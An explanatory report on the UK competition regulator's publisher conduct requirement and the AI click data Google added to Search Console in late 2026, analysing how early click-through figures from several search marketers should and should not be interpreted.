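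The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the duty covers the lawn-care site as well as the Daily Mail. It applies wherever the publisher is based, but only to AI answers shown to people in the UK, so a British newspaper isn't entitled to data about its American readers.

The requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the notice. When Fox posted in July, the CMA had already made its order, but Google did not yet have to comply. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers.

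The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* mention clicks and click-through rates, but the binding sentence doesn't. The notes describe what the regulator expects, and Google may take another approach if it can show that it still complies. The table compares these expectations with what Google had provided by 4 December.

| What the CMA expects | What Google provided |
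|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features | In the report since June |
| Clicks from AI features | In the report since 1 December |
| Click-through rate | In the report since 1 December |
| Data for each publisher, separate from ordinary results | A separate AI report for each site |
| An easy way to identify AI clicks and judge their quality | A tag in the web address, for UK clicks |

The CMA's decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), did not demand finer detail, such as separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The regulator said it had not yet seen "a convincing case" that the rules needed this detail to be effective.

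The CMA also describes the click-through rate as the percentage of users who click, whereas Google divides clicks by impressions. If one person sees the lawn-care site's link in four AI Mode responses and clicks once, the rate is 100% by the CMA's description and 25% by Google's. Google's method makes sense for a report that has always counted impressions, but it gives lower rates when people ask follow-up questions.

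The CMA announced that Google must publish compliance reports every six months for the first year. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to state how far it has followed the CMA's interpretation, so Google will have to explain differences like this one if the CMA considers them important.

### From the UK to the rest of the world

Google extended the impressions report gradually over the summer. On 11 August, Schwartz found it in all of the roughly 25 Search Console profiles he checked and wrote that everyone had it. John Mueller of Google said it had not yet reached every site, and Schwartz then corrected himself in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026).

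Mueller added that Google shows the report only to sites with enough data. Owners of very small sites may therefore never see one. Even if every owner who had a report published it, the total would leave out AI clicks to sites below Google's threshold.

On 31 August, Google said that the report had reached all sites worldwide (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*). *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the same day that the opt-out switch was also being rolled out worldwide. Site owners could now opt out of Google's AI features, three months before they got any click data.

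When Search Engine Journal asked about further data at the start of November, Google had nothing to announce. On 29 November, an anonymous source told Schwartz that click data would arrive "in the coming weeks". Schwartz guessed in *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report* (2026) that Google would begin with a small group of users under a confidentiality agreement. Two days later, Google announced the data for sites everywhere.

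### What Google added on 1 December

Mrinalini Loew made the main announcement in a post on Google's company blog, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (2026). Google's developer blog also covered the new data that month, in *Deeper insights into your Search generative AI and property group performance in Search Console*, and published a companion post, *How to be heard within the AI search conversation* (2026).

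#### Clicks and click-through rate

Google counts an AI click each time a user goes to a website from an AI feature in Search, according to the help page quoted in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). The click count and click-through rate both combine data from AI Overviews and AI Mode.

The owner of the lawn-care site can now see that 20 of its 100 clicks from Search came from AI features, so the other 80 came from elsewhere in Search. This subtraction doesn't work for impressions. If 1,000 people see the site in both an AI Overview and the ordinary results, the main report counts one impression per results page, for a total of 1,000, and the AI report also shows 1,000. Subtracting leaves zero, even though the ordinary link appeared 1,000 times. The owner therefore can't calculate the click-through rate of ordinary links by subtracting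 the AI figures from the totals.

Google also gave owners click data for dates before the release, so Wilson-Beales could compare click-through rates for two periods on the day the data came out.

#### Query groups

Search Console's Insights report shows site owners topic groups for the queries that led to their site's appearances in AI features. Google does not list the individual queries.

Query groups already existed for Search as a whole. Google names each group after its best-performing query and shows a few examples, and owners can click through to the full list of queries (Google's *Insights report*). When these groups launched, Mueller said they included queries from AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Query Groups Report Comes To Google Search Console Insights* pointed out that owners couldn't separate those queries from the rest. The new groups cover only AI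 features and don't include the full list.

Google told owners it was protecting users' privacy, since so many of these queries are "one-of-a-kind". That is a good reason to withhold a long question that mentions someone's illness and home town, but a weaker one for withholding "how to kill moss in a lawn", which thousands of people may have typed. Google already leaves out rare queries and lists common ones in the main performance report, and it could presumably do the same here.

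Without the queries, an owner can't tell which questions bring readers. A group about lawn weeds might include people asking whether a herbicide is safe for dogs, who often click through for details, and people asking when to mow, who rarely do. The owner would see only their combined figures.

#### AI impression share

The third addition, impression share, shows how visible a site is on a given topic. Schwartz listed it with the other new data, but Search Engine Journal reported on 1 December that impression share and the AI query groups were still to come. The next day, *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted Google's updated guide for site owners, which already advised them to check their impression share by topic. Google had documented the feature by then, though most owners may not yet have been able to use it.

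In online advertising, impression share is the number of times an ad appeared divided by the number of times it could have appeared. If Google uses a similar definition here, a lawn-care site with 300 impressions in AI answers about weeds and a share of 30% could work out that it had about 1,000 chances to appear. Site owners could then roughly estimate how many AI answers Google shows on their topics, which only Google has known until now. They would still not know how many people clicked on other sites' links.

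#### Discover, and what is missing

Google also added the new data to the Discover report but kept it separate, so a website owner who wants the total clicks from Google's AI features has to add the counts from the two reports.

The AI report omits average position, which the main report includes. It also doesn't separate clicks on a small icon in the text from clicks on a large source card, so if Google redesigns its links and a site's clicks go up, the owner can't tell from the report which kind of link was responsible.

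Large publishers often collect Search Console data through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software request the figures. Google's June help pages describe a button for exporting the AI data and don't mention the API. In November Google announced new filtering and reporting options for the API, but it is unclear whether they cover the AI reports. Without API access to those reports, a publisher with many sites would have to export the data by hand.

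### A tag on clicks from the UK

Search Console doesn't show what visitors do after they click, such as whether they read the page for five minutes, bought something or left at once. The CMA wanted publishers to be able to judge this for themselves, and asked for a way to identify AI clicks when they arrive.

By 4 December, Google was adding a tag to the web address when someone in the UK clicked a link in an AI Overview or AI Mode. The tag is a URL parameter, a short piece of text at the end of the address (Southern, 2026, *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*). Publishers can use their own analytics software to pick out visits that carry the tag and compare them with other visits.

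Publishers could use the tag to test part of Reid's claim about quality clicks. Their analytics should show whether visitors from AI features stay longer than visitors from ordinary results. But they can't use it to tell whether AI Overviews removed only bounce clicks, because it marks only the visits that still happen.

Southern found that the tag stays in the address when people share it. If a reader copies a tagged link and sends it to ten friends who open it, the publisher's software may record eleven visits from Google's AI features when only one came from there. He recommended also checking the referrer, the information a browser passes on about the page a visitor came from, and counting a tagged visit only if the referrer is Google. Browsers and apps don't always pass this information on, so the check will probably also remove some real AI clicks.

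Even with these errors, the tag lets UK publishers count clicks from their own records, which Search Console doesn't let them do. They can compare that count with the UK clicks in Google's report, and a large gap would be a reason to ask questions. The check isn't fully independent, because Google still decides which clicks to tag.

### Why the clicks arrived in December

In the announcement, Google wrote that it wanted to help websites "optimize for all the ways people are searching". It had said in June that it would add more metrics over time. Neither statement explains why owners got click data in December and not in June.

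The UK deadline is a more specific explanation. Google launched the impressions report on the day of the CMA's order, in the UK first, and added clicks two days before it had to comply. In its June post, Google said it was engaging with the CMA and other regulators. It had also told the CMA it expected to launch parts of the opt-out control that month, according to PPC Land. In August, the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) described the features Google was already rolling out as early steps towards compliance.

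Google also did more than the CMA required. It gave click data to website owners worldwide, although the order covers only AI answers shown in the UK. It also included query groups and impression share, which the regulator had not asked for. Building one report for everyone may have been easier than building a separate UK version, or Google may have planned to release the click data anyway.

The deadline therefore probably influenced the date, but there is no direct evidence that Google would have withheld the click data without it. Evidence of the regulator's influence is strongest for the tag. Google added it only to clicks from the UK, where the CMA had asked for a way to identify them, although publishers in every country would find it useful.

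## What the first AI click data show

When Google gave site owners their AI click counts on 1 December 2026, it also wrote that AI features were "sending billions of clicks to the web every week". It added that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Within a week, search marketers had compared the click-through claim with their own reports. Some found AI rates far below their usual rate, while others found rates several times higher. Google's figure is compatible with all of these results.

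### The same "billions", and a new 50%

The first statement, which Schwartz quoted from Google's announcement, nearly repeats what Fox wrote in July. Google again gave no exact count, dates or method, so Search Engine Journal's original objection still stands. Readers can't tell whether the number has grown since July.

The second statement is more specific. Among sites with daily impressions in AI features, Google wrote, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall". In 2024 Budaraju said simply that links in AI Overviews had a higher click-through rate than normal results. The claims are compatible, because Google's earlier ones concerned the same page and query, while the new one covers everything a site appears for. But the new claim is much more modest. If half the sites do better in AI features, the other half do the same or worse, and the typical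 site does about equally well in both.

Google counted every site once, whatever its size. In the invented example below, five small sites have 1,000 AI impressions each and five large ones have 100,000 each.

| | Five small sites | Five large sites | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI impressions | 5,000 | 500,000 | 505,000 |
| AI clicks | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| AI CTR | 4% | 1% | 1.03% |
| Overall CTR | 3% | 3% | 3% |

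Half of these sites have a higher click-through rate in AI features than overall, as Google wrote. But when the ten sites are pooled (all clicks divided by all impressions), their links in AI answers get clicked only about 1% of the time, a third of the overall rate. The large sites have 99% of the AI impressions, so they almost entirely determine the pooled rate. A plain average of the ten sites' AI rates would be 2.5%, which isn't typical of either group.

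Google's 50% also leaves out sites that don't appear in AI features every day. Some of those never appear at all, including any that lose readers to AI answers that don't link to them. A site with only one AI impression a day would seem to qualify. Google didn't say what period it used, but over a month, one click from 30 impressions would give that site an AI CTR of 3.3%, and no clicks would give it 0%, so a single click could determine which half it falls into.

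#### A part compared with the whole

If "Search overall" means the totals in Google's overall performance report, the comparison also counts AI clicks on both sides, because that report includes AI data. This overlap would matter little if total impressions were simply the sum of AI and ordinary impressions. A site whose AI click-through rate was higher than its overall rate would then have an even larger gap between its AI rate and the rate for its ordinary links.

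But they don't add up, because the main report counts one impression when a site appears in both the AI Overview and the ordinary results. For example, on 1,000 searches where both links appear, the lawn-care site gets 20 clicks from its AI link and 80 from its ordinary one. It also appears far down the page on 19,000 other searches, where it has no AI link and gets 100 clicks. Its overall CTR is 1% (200 clicks from 20,000 impressions) and its AI CTR is 2%. Google would put it in the half with the higher AI rate, even though its ordinary link got four times as many clicks as its AI link when both appeared.

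Under these counting rules, a site is in that half only if its AI links have a higher CTR than its appearances on searches where it has no AI link. Many sites meet that condition easily because they appear near the bottom of the results for thousands of loosely related searches. A higher AI rate may therefore reflect how rarely people click those low listings as much as how often they click AI links.

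#### New visitors

Google also said that day that "nearly a third" of clicks from AI features take people to a site they haven't visited from Search in the past year, as quoted in *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026). This suggests that AI features help people discover websites, but the quoted figure comes with no equivalent for ordinary results. If a third of ordinary clicks also go to such sites, AI features are no better at helping people discover them. The figure also leaves out earlier visits that didn't come from Search, so someone who reads a newspaper in its app every morning could still count as a new visitor.

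### What ten sites can hide

On the day of the release, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) reported on a check of ten sites, whose combined AI CTR was less than half of their combined CTR in web search. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's 50%, because the check is evidence about a typical AI impression at those ten sites, whereas Google's figure concerns a typical site. In the invented example, the ten sites' pooled AI rate is a third of their overall rate, yet half of them have an AI rate above their own average.

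Data from real sites show how far one site can pull a pooled click-through rate (CTR). *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) covers sites with a total of 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a pooled CTR of 0.15%. The ten sites Schwartz charted had individual CTRs from 0.09% to 4.74%, and only half were below 1%.

One site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so its CTR works out to about 0.11%. The remaining sites had roughly 12 million impressions and 79,000 clicks, a CTR of about 0.66%. Leaving out that one site makes the pooled rate more than four times as high. Both pooled rates are correct, but the one that includes every site mostly describes a single website.

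Schwartz's site, Search Engine Roundtable, had a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.7% in the AI report and 0.4% overall. He found the same pattern at many similar sites and the reverse at others. When he polled search marketers on X and LinkedIn, somewhat more said their CTR was higher in the main report than said it was higher in the AI report, though not by a large margin. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents were self-selected, but the result roughly fits Google's 50% figure.

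The kinds of pages on a site can reverse the comparison too. On 7 December, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported that AI links had a lower CTR than regular results site-wide. On the same pages, however, AI links had the higher rate for every type of page except homepages. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| | Ordinary results | AI features |
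|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 400 clicks from 1,000 impressions (40%) | 20 from 100 (20%) |
| Articles | 90 from 9,000 (1%) | 38 from 1,900 (2%) |
| Whole site | 490 from 10,000 (4.9%) | 58 from 2,000 (2.9%) |

People who type a site's name into Google usually click its homepage, which raises the site's overall click rate in ordinary results. AI answers mostly link to articles, which get few clicks per impression wherever they appear. An editor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that readers ignore the site's AI links, even though readers click its articles at twice the rate in AI answers as in ordinary results.

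Comparing the same pages is fairer than comparing whole sites, but the searches still differ. An article may have an AI link on searches that match it closely and an ordinary link at the bottom of the results page on hundreds that don't. Site owners can't remove this difference without seeing the individual queries.

### Publishers and local businesses

Wilson-Beales checked a group of publishers' websites on the day of the release. Their AI CTR was usually below their overall rate in Search. On the typical site, AI features brought what he calls a noticeable minority of clicks. He doesn't claim that this refutes Google, because his sites aren't a fair sample of the web. But he advises publishers to check their own data before repeating the 50% figure in a board meeting.

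He also compared two periods and found that AI impressions rose on every site while AI CTR fell on most of them, so AI clicks could have gone up or down.

Discover looked worse for publishers. For most of the sites, AI features accounted for a large share of their visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of their clicks. People may read the AI summary and move on, or Google may add summaries to stories that few people would have opened anyway. Wilson-Beales points out that the report can't separate these explanations.

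He found one apparent advantage for news. On two sites, he sorted the pages with the most AI clicks by date, and recent articles had a higher AI CTR than older ones. But they also had a higher CTR in Search overall, so the advantage probably isn't specific to AI features. Some AI clicks on news may also come from Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report includes these clicks.

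Sanchez found the opposite pattern at five small businesses. He works for BlakSheep Creative, a marketing agency, and took the figures from its clients' reports for 5 September to 4 December.

| Client | AI CTR | Overall CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Bin-cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
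| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The title service got 1,710 clicks from 60,500 AI impressions. Those clicks made up about half of its total from Google. The agency sells search marketing and chose which results to publish, and its chart includes only clients with enough AI traffic to compare. But the figures come from Search Console, and they show that AI features can be a major source of visits for a business.

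What these companies sell may explain much of the contrast. A summary of a news story can satisfy a reader, but someone who needs an office cleaned or furniture stored has to contact a company, and a link in the AI answer is a convenient way to do it. This fits the randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks mainly on informational searches. The companies' low overall click-through rates also make it easier for their AI rates to exceed them. The portable storage company has the lowest AI rate of the five, but that rate is almost five times its overall CTR, which is only 0.25%.

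### Four weeks without AI links

*We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026) describes how Shepard estimated his site's clicks from AI search before Google released any click counts. He used the new switch in Search Console to take the site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode for 28 days. It had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day. Its links disappeared from AI answers within an hour and returned almost as fast when he reversed the choice.

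Shepard compared the site's total clicks on days when it was included in AI features with those on days when it wasn't, and attributed the difference to AI links. He estimated that people clicked those links 0.9% of the time (plausible range 0.7% to 1.1%), compared with an overall click-through rate of about 0.4%. AI links made up about 10% of the site's impressions but about 21% of its clicks.

The AI share of clicks is the AI share of impressions times the AI CTR, divided by the overall CTR. Shepard's rounded inputs give 10% × 0.9% ÷ 0.4%, or 22.5%, close to his 21%, but the estimate is uncertain. *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026), an October article on the same test, reports that Shepard put AI links at about 8% of impressions. That figure and the bottom of his CTR range give an AI share of 14%, while 10% of impressions and the top of the range give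 about 28%.

#### A halo effect?

Shepard also reported that the site's ordinary results got fewer clicks while its AI links were gone. He attributes this to a "halo effect", in which people who see a site twice on a page may trust it more and be more likely to click one of its links. He estimated the effect at around 2.3%, which brought the share of clicks that depended on AI features to 23%.

The site is too small to establish an effect of that size. Shepard's figures imply 5,000 to 10,000 impressions and 20 to 40 clicks a day, or about 560 to 1,120 clicks in four weeks. A 2.3% change in that total is 13 to 26 clicks, and totals of that size commonly vary by 25 or 30 through chance. Shepard found the effect strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility, which gives it some support, and he considers the data "pretty compelling". Southern's description of it as only a possible lift is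 safer.

The main estimate is less likely to be due to chance, because 21% of clicks would be about 120 to 235 over the four weeks, well beyond that kind of variation. Other causes are harder to rule out. The site published new posts during the test, and searches for its name changed too, according to Schwartz. Shepard also had no similar site that stayed in AI features for comparison, which could have shown, for example, whether people were searching less for that subject in general.

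His method also has trouble separating the two effects he reports. When a site opts out, it loses the clicks on its AI links. Some of those readers may click its ordinary result instead, which offsets part of the loss, while a halo effect would make the loss larger. Total clicks show only the net result. If a few readers did switch to the ordinary link, AI links had been getting more than 21% of the clicks. The net loss is more useful to a site owner considering opting out.

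Shepard warns that one site can't represent others and that he had worked to get his pages linked in AI answers, which may have raised their share. Since December, he has been able to test the estimate directly. Sanchez found that the new reports already contained about three months of click history, so Shepard's report should include AI clicks from at least some of the days when his site was in AI features.

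### From a few sites to the whole web

None of these samples can be scaled up to check Google's weekly total, partly because they are tiny. Google's wording implies at least 2 billion clicks a week. Even if all 250,000 AI clicks that Schwartz counted had come in a single week, they would be one in 8,000 of that minimum.

Who is in the samples matters more than their size, since a good random sample can be small. The figures published so far come from search marketers, their clients and publishers. These samples are unlikely to include site owners who have never heard of Search Console, or whose sites get too little AI traffic for a report. In *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (2026), the search consultant Marie Haynes analysed her own data to help other site owners use the reports. One site's data can be good for that purpose and still provide almost no information about a worldwide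 total.

The rates also can't be used directly to estimate total clicks, because they are measured per link shown to a user, and an AI answer usually links to several sites. If an answer shows links to five sites, each with a CTR of 0.9%, it gets about 4.5 clicks per 100 views, compared with 0.9 if it links to only one. A site's new AI CTR is therefore not comparable with Pew's figure of about 1 click per 100 visits.

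A rough calculation shows how much the choice of sample matters. It uses the highest outside estimate of AI Overviews from mid-2026, about 54 billion a week, and assumes that readers see links to five sites in each. Both inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out AI Mode.

| Rate taken from | CTR per site | Clicks per 100 AI Overviews | AI clicks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's sites, pooled | 0.15% | 0.75 | 0.4 billion |
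| Shepard's site | 0.9% | 4.5 | 2.4 billion |
| Sanchez's title service | 2.8% | 14 | 7.6 billion |

The first row is far below Google's claim, the second just reaches it and the third exceeds it several times over. Someone could pick a sample to support almost any view of the July figure. To choose properly, a researcher would need to know how Google's AI impressions are spread across large and small sites, countries and subjects, and only Google has that information.

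A much larger pool of reports would narrow the range. Companies that sell search software already collect data from many clients through Search Console's API. But according to Wilson-Beales, Google hasn't added AI impressions or clicks to the API, so these companies can't yet collect them automatically.

### Clicks received and clicks displaced

Even a perfect count of AI clicks can't show how many clicks on ordinary search results AI features displaced. The title service in Sanchez's data got about half of its clicks from AI features, but its report can't show how many visitors its ordinary results would have brought if those features hadn't been there.

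Opting out doesn't supply the missing number. When Shepard removed his site, Google kept showing AI Overviews for the same searches, with links to other sites. His test therefore measures the value of having a link in AI answers that will appear regardless. Agarwal and Sen's experiment hid the AI Overviews themselves. The difference is easiest to see with one site and three situations, using invented numbers in line with the two results:

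| The same group of searches | Clicks to the site |
|---|---|
| Google shows no AI Overviews | 100 |
| Google shows AI Overviews that link to the site | 60 |
| Google shows AI Overviews, but the site has opted out | 46 |

The site loses 40% of its clicks when AI Overviews arrive and another 23% of the remainder if it opts out. Its owner could sensibly keep the AI links and still wish Google had never introduced the feature. Shepard is right that a site may lose many clicks by opting out, but that doesn't show that AI Overviews have brought it more readers than it had before.

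Nor can owners look back to a time before AI Overviews, because the reports began with only about three months of clicks.

Experiments on individual pages have the same problem. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, reported that when one company tested changes to web pages, most changes that moved AI impressions had no clear effect on organic traffic. The AI clicks may have been too few to notice. If a site gets 5% of its clicks from AI features, a 20% rise in AI impressions at the same CTR adds only 1% to its traffic. Or the extra AI clicks may have come from people who would otherwise have used the site's ordinary links. Google released the click counts the day after Southern's article appeared, so in future tests a company can check whether AI clicks rise while the site's total stays flat. That would be a sign that AI clicks were replacing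 clicks on the site's ordinary links. The company still couldn't count the people who read the AI answer and visited no site.
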